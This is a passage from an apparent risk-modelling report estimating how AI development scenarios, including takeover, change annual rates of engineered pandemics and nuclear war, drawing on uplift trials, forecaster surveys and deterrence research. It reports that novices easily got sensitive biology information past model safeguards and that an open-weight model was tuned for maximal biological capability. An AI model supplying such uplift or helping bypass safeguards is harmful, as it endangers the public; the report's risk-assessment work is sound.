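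### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI raises the ability term, a. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus.

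The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

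Few people finished in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. For a tripling, the chance was 73%. The interval for the main endpoint also extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%. That would be an increase of just over 10 percentage points, so the result doesn't quite rule out an effect as large as GovAI's first threshold. (The threshold is for a complete project over three months, whereas the trial used separate, partly simplified tasks.)

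Even so, the result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for the internet group was 12%. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast for the AI group was 27%, five times the actual figure.

The trial's results can be used in the GovAI model, although Righetti did not have them. The trial's participants resemble the model's two less trained groups. If AI makes these groups 1.4 times as able and changes nothing else, the total risk rises by 13%, because most of the baseline risk comes from PhDs. If the multiplier is 2.62, its upper limit, the total risk rises by 49%. Both figures are far below the experts' fivefold increase.

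Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

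Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 the obstacle was turning AI models' answers into successful laboratory work. One explanation is a lack of hand skills, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another explanation is bad advice. SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Better models could correct this even if users' hand skills did not improve.

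A modeller should therefore not use 1.4 for later years, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result also does not describe a typical attacker, because the researchers paid the participants, who attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and supplied the laboratory and materials.

These sources are also not fully independent. Righetti used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey to set several inputs and is a senior author of the trial. The agreement between the GovAI multiplier and the survey's is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate studies.

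### Developers' thresholds and open models

AI companies report the results of their own tests against capability thresholds, not as yearly hazard rates. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post, summarises the thresholds as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CBRN-3" both meant that a model could substantially help novices to create or obtain dangerous weapons, while OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CBRN-4" meant that it could substantially help experts to develop new threats. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in 2025.

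Testing has since moved closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests of OpenAI's model, including predicting which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support, developing new computational methods and carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests are more relevant to whether a model can help experts or automate work than to whether it can coach novices.

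Passing a novice threshold should change a risk model differently from passing an expert threshold. In the GovAI model, 20% of PhDs can already make a virus, so AI can raise their success rate at most fivefold, while the rate among everyone else could rise a thousandfold. Helping experts affects g and the number of deaths more, because it could make the pathogens more dangerous. Automation could have both effects if it let people without laboratory skills hand over the practical work.

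There is some evidence that trained people have used AI in concerning ways. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five cases and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily, since no law required it to. A modeller can't use this count as N, because these were suspicious research projects and not attempted attacks. The cases do show that a company can sometimes notice what users of its own service are doing.

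A developer can't restrict how people use a model once it has released the weights, the numbers needed to run the model, because anyone can then run it on their own computers. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to learn what an adversary could do with it. The modified model beat the human expert baseline on some tests but scored below it on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that task.

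The experts' figure of 0.4% with safeguards therefore applies only while models that could help an attacker stay behind a company's filters, and only if those filters work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Screening of DNA orders works the same way whichever model the attacker uses, so it would be the safeguard most likely to last.

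### Is biological risk lowest where takeover risk is highest?

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against the view that superintelligence should be built quickly because it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. AI speeds up science in general, so the knowledge needed for an extinction-level pathogen arrives sooner, even if every model refuses to help with weapons. AI could remove this danger completely only by controlling all scientific work, which in practice means controlling the world.

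On this view, biological risk rises until AI is powerful enough to prevent it. Keeping the total low requires a very short gap between AI that accelerates biology and AI that controls everything. But a short gap leaves little time to make AI safe, so the scenarios with the least biological risk also have the greatest risk of AI takeover.

If that is right, biological catastrophes are concentrated in the futures that humans would otherwise have kept, and ignoring the connection understates the value of preventing them. But the argument is about the total risk over the gap, not the yearly rate, which may be high just before a takeover. A model with a separate exposure time for each scenario already assigns less risk to a short gap, so also lowering the hazard rate in takeover worlds for this reason would count the same effect twice.

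The essay also suggests that AI compresses the danger into fewer years. Suppose science without AI would take a century to reach some level, at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and AI gets it there in a decade. The total risk over the century is about 9.5%. If all of that risk falls within the decade instead, the hazard rate is about 1% a year. A modeller who shortened the exposure time but kept the rate at 0.1% would get a total of only about 1%.

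Whether this is right depends on what causes the catastrophe. Laboratory accidents increase with the number of experiments, so doing a century of research in a decade might well produce a century's worth of accidents. The number of attacks depends more on how much time passes, because faster research doesn't make a fanatic proportionally more likely to act in a given year. If the dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.5% yearly risk of attack, passing through it in 3 years instead of 30 lowers the total risk from 14% to 1.5%. But laws, stockpiles and vaccine factories also take time to put in place, so s and g are likely to be worse during a fast transition. According to the essay, the danger per year would be higher, though the total might not be.

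Several commenters thought the estimate left out defence. One objected that it assumes AI speeds up biological research but not the means of managing that research. Another compared biology with computer security, where defenders who get a new model shortly before attackers do can use it to find and fix weaknesses. A third agreed about computers but said that nobody knows whether defence wins in biology, and that the United States is less prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19. The same commenter added that the internet has also made biological attacks easier, perhaps fourfold, but that nobody concluded it should have been shut down.

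The essay dismisses the balance between offence and defence as irrelevant, because any path from no ability to some ability raises the risk. But estimating a hazard rate also requires knowing how large the risk is, and whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million depends on the defences. The argument is also specific to extinction. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity may need much less new knowledge, so its rate today is probably not zero.

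Another commenter accepted most of the analysis but argued that developers could also steer AI towards defence, whether or not they accelerate it. For instance, they could train models to monitor for outbreaks or spot early signs of a weapons project. The commenter thought this might gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount, and admitted that stronger surveillance is also frightening. In the model, steering lowers s and g without requiring a delay, so a race world in which companies and governments invest heavily in defence could have a lower hazard rate than a delay world in which they don't.

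### More time for safeguards or for spreading tools

Biological risk may be lower in a delay world because governments would have more time to build safeguards. Some are already on the way. Homeland Security News Wire lists a *Science* report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also describes RAND's advice to combine restricted access, screening, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, since no single safeguard is enough.

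Risk might be higher because a halt at the frontier doesn't stop progress on less advanced models or specialised tools. The makers of open models could narrow the gap with the frontier as computing power grows, like the lagging country in Gan's model of a pause. RAND finds that specialised AI tools for biology are growing in number and sophistication, and that AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to use them. Hindustan Times notes that some of these tools need much less computing power than a general model. Inspectors who count chips to enforce a treaty might therefore miss them.

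The experts' forecasts show roughly how much the total risk depends on the order of events. The next table uses an annual risk of 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, and assumes that the AI transition ends the risk in every case.

| Course of events | Chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 5-year race without safeguards | 6.1% |
| 20-year delay, safeguards from the start | 7.7% |
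| 20-year delay, safeguards after 5 years | 11.6% |
| 20-year delay, safeguards fail after 5 years | 18.8% |
| 20-year delay without safeguards | 22.2% |

Even the best delay carries slightly more total risk than the race, although its yearly rate is only a third as high. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, one about the yearly rate and the other about the length of exposure. The delay would have the lower total if superintelligence built in a hurry did not end biological risk, since the danger would then continue after the race. It would also have the lower total if the race pushed the rate above 1.6% a year, because five years at that rate carry about as much risk as twenty at 0.4%.

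### Multipliers for each scenario

In the estimates below, a multiplier of 1 means the yearly rate with no further contribution from AI. In a race, ability rises fastest and companies have the least reason to hold back a model until safeguards are ready. An agreed slowdown keeps ability near its present level and gives governments time to reduce s, unless open models and biological tools spread too far first. A technical plateau also keeps ability near its present level, but safeguards are less certain because governments have not shown through a treaty that they can cooperate. War could add states to the count of attackers and weaken the supervision of laboratories, and none of the estimates above covers these effects well. A government's ability to contain an outbreak also affects g, but belongs under state capacity.

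The multiplier for a takeover world is the one for the path leading to it. It excludes attacks by a misaligned AI seeking control, because those count as takeovers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

A modeller should apply the multipliers to a baseline for the event being modelled, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, and not to the 0.3% baseline for much smaller epidemics. The multipliers probably understate the increase in risk for the worst pandemics. An event that is impossible today has a baseline of zero, which no multiplier can raise, so the modeller has to add a rate instead.

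Some baselines, such as Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, already account for future technology, including AI. Weighted by the path probabilities in the earlier two-way table, the central multipliers average 3.2, so a modeller who starts from such a baseline should first divide each multiplier by 3.2. The rate is then about 1.3 times the overall average in a race and about 0.6 times in an agreed slowdown.

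| Scenario | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.1 | 4 | 7 | Low: the result of Hong and colleagues, applied to novices in the GovAI model. Central: the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast without safeguards; judgement that stronger AI and partial safeguards roughly cancel. High: Righetti. |
| Agreed slowdown | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Low: the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast with safeguards. Central: judgement that these safeguards take 5 of 20 years to arrive. High: the same institute's forecast without safeguards. |
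| Technical plateau | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | Low: as for the race. Central: judgement, closer to the trial than to the forecasts because AI stays near its present level. High: the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for the virology test that AI has already passed. |
| Delay forced by war | 1 | 3 | 10 | Judgement throughout. |
| Takeover after a race | 1.1 | 4 | 7 | Judgement: the same as the race until the takeover. |

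## Estimating nuclear risk in each scenario

A modeller can estimate the rate of nuclear war in each AI scenario by starting from forecasts of nuclear war in general and asking how far the scenario would raise or lower them. Righetti assembles a rate for bioterrorism from measured parts, but that isn't possible here because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other and nobody can run a trial of one.

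### Baseline forecasts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, run by the Forecasting Research Institute with the Open Nuclear Network. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. A catastrophe meant one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

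The respondents answered in the spring of 2024, about 21 years before the deadline. If the rate is constant, the experts' 5% is equivalent to 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/21), or 0.24% a year. The table gives annual rates for the other groups, calculated the same way, and adds two forecasts from the XPT, which are for a much larger catastrophe.

| Forecasters | Event | Total probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
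| Experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| US public, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 10% | 0.50% |
| Experts, XPT, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |

Experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of five, and the experts differ even more among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to 0.97% a year. Worried respondents pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Others replied that deterrence has worked since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities. Superforecasters have the better track record, but mostly on questions that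 resolve within six months, so it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast to 2045.

A modeller who treats every expert as equally likely to be right needs the mean forecast rather than the median. Williams and colleagues don't give the mean, but we can calculate a minimum from the quartiles. A quarter of the experts gave at least 18.5%, another quarter at least 5% and another at least 1%, so the mean can't be below 6.1%, or 0.3% a year.

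The XPT rows are a reason for caution about small differences between rates. The death of a tenth of humanity can't be more likely than the death of 10 million people, yet the superforecasters' yearly rate is slightly higher for the larger event. The XPT superforecasters were partly different people, and they answered in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. For a model of the larger catastrophe, 0.1% a year is a reasonable reading of the expert forecasts, although only 12 nuclear experts took part in the XPT. The 0.5% to 0.6% a year that Denkenberger and colleagues use for full-scale nuclear war is more than twice the median expert's rate for a catastrophe with the lower threshold of 10 million deaths.

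### From events to AI scenarios

None of these forecasts is conditional on AI progress. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) also reports unconditional forecasts, collected from the best forecasters on Metaculus. These forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028 and a 5% chance that China would abandon its no-first-use policy. The LEAP panel did make forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, but they cover AI-related catastrophes of every kind and don't isolate nuclear war. LEAP is a three-year survey, according to *Introducing LEAP*, and its questions on security and geopolitics are the obvious place to look for a forecast of nuclear war under each scenario.

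A modeller who has no direct forecast for an AI scenario can use events that the scenario would make more or less likely. Williams and colleagues asked respondents how their forecasts for 2045 would change if certain events happened by 2030 or if governments adopted certain policies. The table gives the median answers as multiples of each respondent's original forecast.

| Event or policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
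|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States, over 500 deaths in a year | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Fighting between China and the United States, over 500 deaths in a year | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Missile submarines become easier to detect | 1 | 1 |
| Major powers assess AI in nuclear command systems together and suspend high-risk uses | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Secure crisis network links all nuclear-armed states | 0.75 | 0.85 |
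| Six risk-reduction policies together | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The figures for events also reflect what one would learn about the world from the event. For example, someone who learned that China will invade Taiwan would also learn that deterrence there had failed. For the policies, respondents were asked only about the effect of the policy itself.

These ratios compare a world with the event to the forecaster's average world, not to a world without the event. The experts gave an invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance. For the average to come out right, the risk without an invasion has to be (1 − 0.25 × 2.3) / 0.75, or 0.57 times the original forecast, so the risk is about four times as high with an invasion as without one. (This treats the medians as if one person had given them.)

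We can use the two numbers to convert a guess about the chance of an invasion of Taiwan into a multiplier for nuclear risk in an AI scenario. If a race raised the chance of an invasion to 50%, the multiplier would be 0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 0.57, or about 1.4. If an agreed slowdown lowered it to 10%, the multiplier would be about 0.7. The 50% and the 10% are invented, and the calculation assumes that AI affects nuclear risk only through Taiwan.

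The effect of a race also depends on how much of today's nuclear risk involves China and the United States, the two countries most likely to race. Experts on relations between the two gave a 15% chance that they would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happens, and the other experts gave 10%. Most saw Russia and NATO as a more likely cause, and Korea, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran also had substantial shares. With a share of 15%, a race that affected only China and the United States would have to nearly quadruple the risk between them to raise the total by 43%. A race that also made Russia doubt its own deterrent could have a larger effect.

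### How an AI race could lead to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. A theory by the political scientist James Fearon explains why rational states may still fail to reach one. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information about their own strength, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. An AI race makes the first two obstacles worse.

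The commitment problem arises when one state expects to lose power permanently. As an invented example, suppose two states share something worth 1. The weaker state has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, but each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, so war is worth 0.3 to the weaker state. It expects to keep only 0.1 once its rival has advanced AI, so attacking now looks better than waiting. Both would be better off if the rival left the weaker state 0.4 forever, but nobody could enforce a promise to do so once the rival had overwhelming power.

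Nuclear retaliation changes this calculation. If a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.6, attacking is worth −0.1 and the weaker state waits, even if it expects to keep only 0.1. An arsenal that can still retaliate after the rival has advanced AI also lets the weaker state keep more than 0.1. If the state expects AI to make its arsenal useless, it also expects to lose this protection and has a reason to act while the weapons still work. If leaders believe AI will eventually disable their arsenals, the danger could therefore peak before any system can do so, even if none ever can.

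Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. A state with a real advantage may be unable to prove it without helping its rival copy or counter it, and a state that has no advantage may appear to be hiding one. Faster research increases the number of secrets and their value. Leaders would also have less time to understand what a new system can do before responding, and no comparable crisis to learn from.

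Militaries could shorten decision times further by putting AI into nuclear command systems. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would do this by 2028, and 15% for China. These figures probably understate the chance, because the question also required public evidence by 2038. One forecaster put the chance of American use at 60% and the chance of public evidence of it at only 35%, which multiply to 21%. The forecasters had limited uses in mind, such as cleaning up noisy signals or planning missile trajectories, with older systems as a check.

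Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons, which remain too expensive to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. They add that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Nuclear risk from military AI may therefore rise more slowly than the abilities of the best models, although states can fear what a rival might build before anyone has adopted it.

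AI could also make war less likely by helping states verify agreements, understand each other's intentions or find a settlement. A forum essay on AI and nuclear war predicts that these benefits will arrive after the danger has grown, because governments would need time to trust the tools. The essay also considers someone who knows only that AI will disrupt the present balance, and who thinks the risk is as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. The average multiplier is then (10 + 0.1) / 2, or about 5. Uncertainty about the direction of the effect therefore justifies a multiplier of 1 only if the possible rise and fall are equal in percentage points.

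### The dispute over deterrence

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether this ability survives matters more than who wins the AI race. They take seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones, but they are not convinced. They point out that nuclear weapons are fairly simple devices, that they are not connected to a network an enemy could hack, and that many are on submarines deep in the ocean.

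A state that feared such an attack would try to protect its arsenal, and Goldstein and Salib regard some of the likely methods as extraordinarily dangerous. The United States could let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a code to stop them. A weak state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness caused by smoke in the atmosphere. Each measure would make retaliation more certain but also raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

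Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make the case that deterrence would hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, they describe three ways to remove a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles. AI could help with each, but probably not enough:

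- **Finding submarines.** AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and defenders can use decoys. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.
- **Finding mobile launchers.** This suits AI better, because it means searching large numbers of images for known vehicles. Defenders can respond cheaply, for example by hanging nets over roads or building dummy launchers.
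- **Cutting communications.** Cyberattacks are the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. But states have backup systems and bunkers 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed orders for use if the government is destroyed.
- **Missile defence.** A system that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it would not stop Russia's.

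The attacker has to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, without a rehearsal. With an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, since a breakthrough that makes one submarine detectable might expose them all, but a president would still have to risk the country on an untested system.

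However, leaders may not require a first strike to destroy every weapon. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make a first strike more tempting well before it could find every weapon. Many academics disagree, because they think that even if a strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal, the other 10% would still devastate the attacker.

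Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. If AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt, there may be what they call windows of vulnerability, when an attack could succeed. Better analysis of existing satellite images would be especially dangerous because the threatened state might not notice the improvement, whereas it could see new missile defences under construction. Even in a fast takeoff, armed forces would need time to test a system and plan around it.

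The two papers differ less on the hazard rate than on deterrence. Winter-Levy also expects states to move their launchers faster, communicate less with their forces and delegate launch authority, all of which makes accidents more likely. States could therefore keep their ability to strike back while the yearly risk of war rises. In the survey, the median respondent would not change their forecast after an accidental explosion, but would triple it after an inadvertent launch, when a state wrongly believes it is under attack. Delegated authority and poor communications seem likely to increase the risk of an inadvertent launch.

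The survey is less helpful on AI and submarines because its question covered only somewhat better detection, not an AI system that might find the whole fleet at once. The median respondent saw no effect from somewhat better detection, which fits the view that deterrence would hold.

If deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the leading AI power to fight more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides without attacking each other directly. They think this need not raise the risk of all-out nuclear war much, as long as nobody invades a nuclear-armed state. The survey respondents seem less sure, because the median expert more than doubled their risk estimate for a scenario in which Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, is invaded.

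### Whether a rival would notice in time and act

A state must also foresee the danger from a rival before it would launch a preventive attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks this prediction into three steps for the case where the United States leads.

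He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence first. China has capable spies, and AI progress would probably take months or years, which leaves time to notice. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence, so they could miss what is happening.

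If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a roughly 60% chance that it acts and delays American AI by at least six months. The possible actions he lists range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage of data centres to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country. China would probably start with the milder actions. It might also hold back because it fears retaliation, expects to catch up quickly or can't tell when American progress has become intolerable, since there is no threshold as clear as a nuclear attack.

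Finally, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance of a successful delay. The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this figure, and it overstates the chance of a serious confrontation to the extent that the United States moves its AI work to protected sites and carries on.

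The 17% figure gives a second way to estimate the race multiplier. At the experts' baseline, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe during a five-year race is 1.2%. The table adds to this the risk from a confrontation, using several guesses about how often a confrontation would end in nuclear catastrophe.

| Chance that a confrontation ends in nuclear catastrophe | Added risk | Race multiplier |
|---|---|---|
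| 1% | 0.2 points | 1.1 |
| 3% | 0.5 points | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 2.4 |
| 30% | 5.0 points | 5.2 |

With the superforecasters' baseline, the 3% row would give a multiplier of 3.1 instead of 1.4, because the same 0.5 points would be added to a much smaller risk. A modeller who switches to the lower baseline but keeps the multiplier is therefore making an extra assumption, which may well be true, that superforecasters would also think a confrontation less likely to go nuclear.

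### How far forecasters disagree about escalation

The multiplier in the last table depends almost entirely on the chance that a confrontation escalates, and experts disagree widely about that chance. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops, one each on China, Russia and North Korea. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and expert forecasters. Each group considered four hypothetical crises in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

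The participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five steps: 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also let a crisis skip steps. For one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last step ranged from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10^21, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

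Much of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying small numbers. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for all five steps, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. They really do disagree about each step, though the difference between their final estimates may mean little. Nuclear specialists were neither more nor less worried than the others, so expertise did not explain the disagreement.

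The same arithmetic applies to the effect of AI. If a race made every step 20% more likely, the chance of reaching the top would rise by a factor of 1.2^5, or 2.5. If it affected only the first two steps, the factor would be 1.4. So a modeller needs to know whether the reason for a crisis still matters after someone has used a nuclear weapon, and the participants disagreed about this too. Eighteen of 39 sets of answers showed the same view of how controllable a nuclear war would be in all four crises, and the other 21 did not. (There were more sets than participants because one person attended two workshops and another attended all three.)

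Several of the workshop discussions are relevant to an AI race, although none was about one. Participants in the China workshop thought threats to the Chinese regime were especially likely to cause escalation, and a state that expected superintelligence to end its independence would see that as such a threat. Some also argued that China would have little need for nuclear weapons by 2029 because the balance of conventional forces was moving in its favour. That argument would no longer hold if AI gave the United States a large conventional advantage.

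Early alerts may be another route, because a state that fears for the survival of its arsenal has more reason to raise the alert early. The participants' answers implied that when an adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert, there is a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people have died. The paper describes early alerts as a promising target for prevention, since governments have seen them before and understand them better than anything that follows a nuclear explosion.

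The Carnegie Endowment advises forecasters to give no more than one significant figure and to state how uncertain they are. Rounded this way, the experts' baseline is 0.2% a year, and a race multiplier of 1.4 is hard to distinguish from 1 or 2. However, estimates of the total risk over two decades vary much less than the workshops' estimates, which were for particular crises. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' estimates spanned a factor of about 20.

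### Delays, enforcement and takeovers

An agreed slowdown would remove much of the fear of a permanent loss of power, since neither side could expect the other to pull far ahead. Governments that can agree on AI might also adopt some of the six policies in the survey, which include a crisis network, safety reviews of nuclear forces and a ban on nuclear tests. The median expert thought adopting all six would halve the risk. But the experts put the chance of each policy being adopted at 20% or less, so halving the risk is closer to a best case than a likely outcome.

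The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, after all the forecasts used here were made. The most similar measure with an estimate is the survey's crisis network, which the experts thought would cut total risk by 25%. The dialogue is unlikely to do as much, because the network would connect all nuclear-armed states and withstand cyberattacks. If the dialogue cut the risk between China and the United States by 25%, and that risk is 15% of the total, total risk would fall by about 4%. Participants in the Carnegie workshops also warned that governments may refuse to use a channel in a crisis or distrust what they hear through it.

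A slowdown that depends on threats is more dangerous. In the version Delaney discusses, China and the United States develop AI slowly and together because each can still attack the other's data centres. He notes that without reliable inspections, each side has a reason to break the agreement first. The shrinking catch-up time in Gan's model would also leave less time to check a suspicion before attacking. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers this arrangement to a race should want data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

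In a technical plateau, the rivalry continues, but neither side expects a sudden and decisive lead. Defenders have time to develop a countermeasure to each improvement in sensors or missiles, as they did during the Cold War. The baseline rate is probably about right here, with some allowance for existing AI spreading through armed forces.

The survey scenario closest to a delay forced by war is an invasion of Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced AI chips. The experts' multiplier of 2.3 raises the total risk over the whole period to 2045 from 5% to 11.5%. If all the extra risk fell within a two-year war, the annual rate in those years would be 3.7%, about 15 times the baseline.

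A takeover scenario that includes a long, tense race also includes that race's nuclear risk. Misaligned AI may even strengthen the motive for a preventive attack, because, as Delaney points out, China would lose its power whether or not American superintelligence obeyed the United States. A sudden takeover might leave no time for a war, but it would do so by shortening the exposure time, without changing the hazard rate.

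### Multipliers for each scenario

A multiplier of 1 in the final table corresponds to the rate in the 2024 forecasts. Some respondents mentioned new military technologies, so these forecasts may already include part of AI's effect. Correcting for this in full, as for biological risk, would mean dividing the central values by their average of 1.3, which gives 1.2 for the race and 0.6 for the agreed slowdown, but the right correction is probably smaller.

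With the central values and the experts' baseline, a five-year race carries a 1.8% risk of nuclear catastrophe, and a twenty-year agreed slowdown carries a 3.8% risk. The race would be riskier overall only if its multiplier exceeded about 3.2, which is possible if a confrontation over AI is likely to escalate. With the superforecasters' baseline and the same multipliers, both risks are about a fifth as large and the comparison is unchanged.

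| Scenario | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | Low: judgement that deterrence holds and states avoid more accidents. Central: judgement, close to the results for a likelier invasion of Taiwan and for a 3% chance that a confrontation escalates. High: Delaney's probabilities with a 30% chance of escalation, which is judgement. |
| Agreed slowdown | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | Low: Williams and colleagues, six policies together. Central: judgement, slightly above the result for a less likely invasion of Taiwan. High: judgement that a slowdown enforced by threats is as dangerous as fighting between China and the United States in the survey by Williams and colleagues. |
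| Technical plateau | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | Judgement throughout. |
| Delay forced by war | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | Williams and colleagues, invasion of Taiwan: lower quartile, rounded median and upper quartile of the experts. |
| Takeover after a race | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | Judgement: the same as the race until the takeover. |

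## Estimating climate risk and state capacity in each scenario

For pandemics and nuclear war, a modeller can multiply a yearly baseline by a factor for each AI scenario. This doesn't work for climate change, which builds up over decades and does most of its damage late. State capacity affects the rate of every catastrophe in the model but isn't a catastrophe itself.

### Why a yearly rate fits climate badly

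Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each year's emissions add to the danger in later years. Nuclear risk does not accumulate in this way, because a war could start in any year and a year without one does not make the next more dangerous. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so a year at the current rate adds about 0.02°C.

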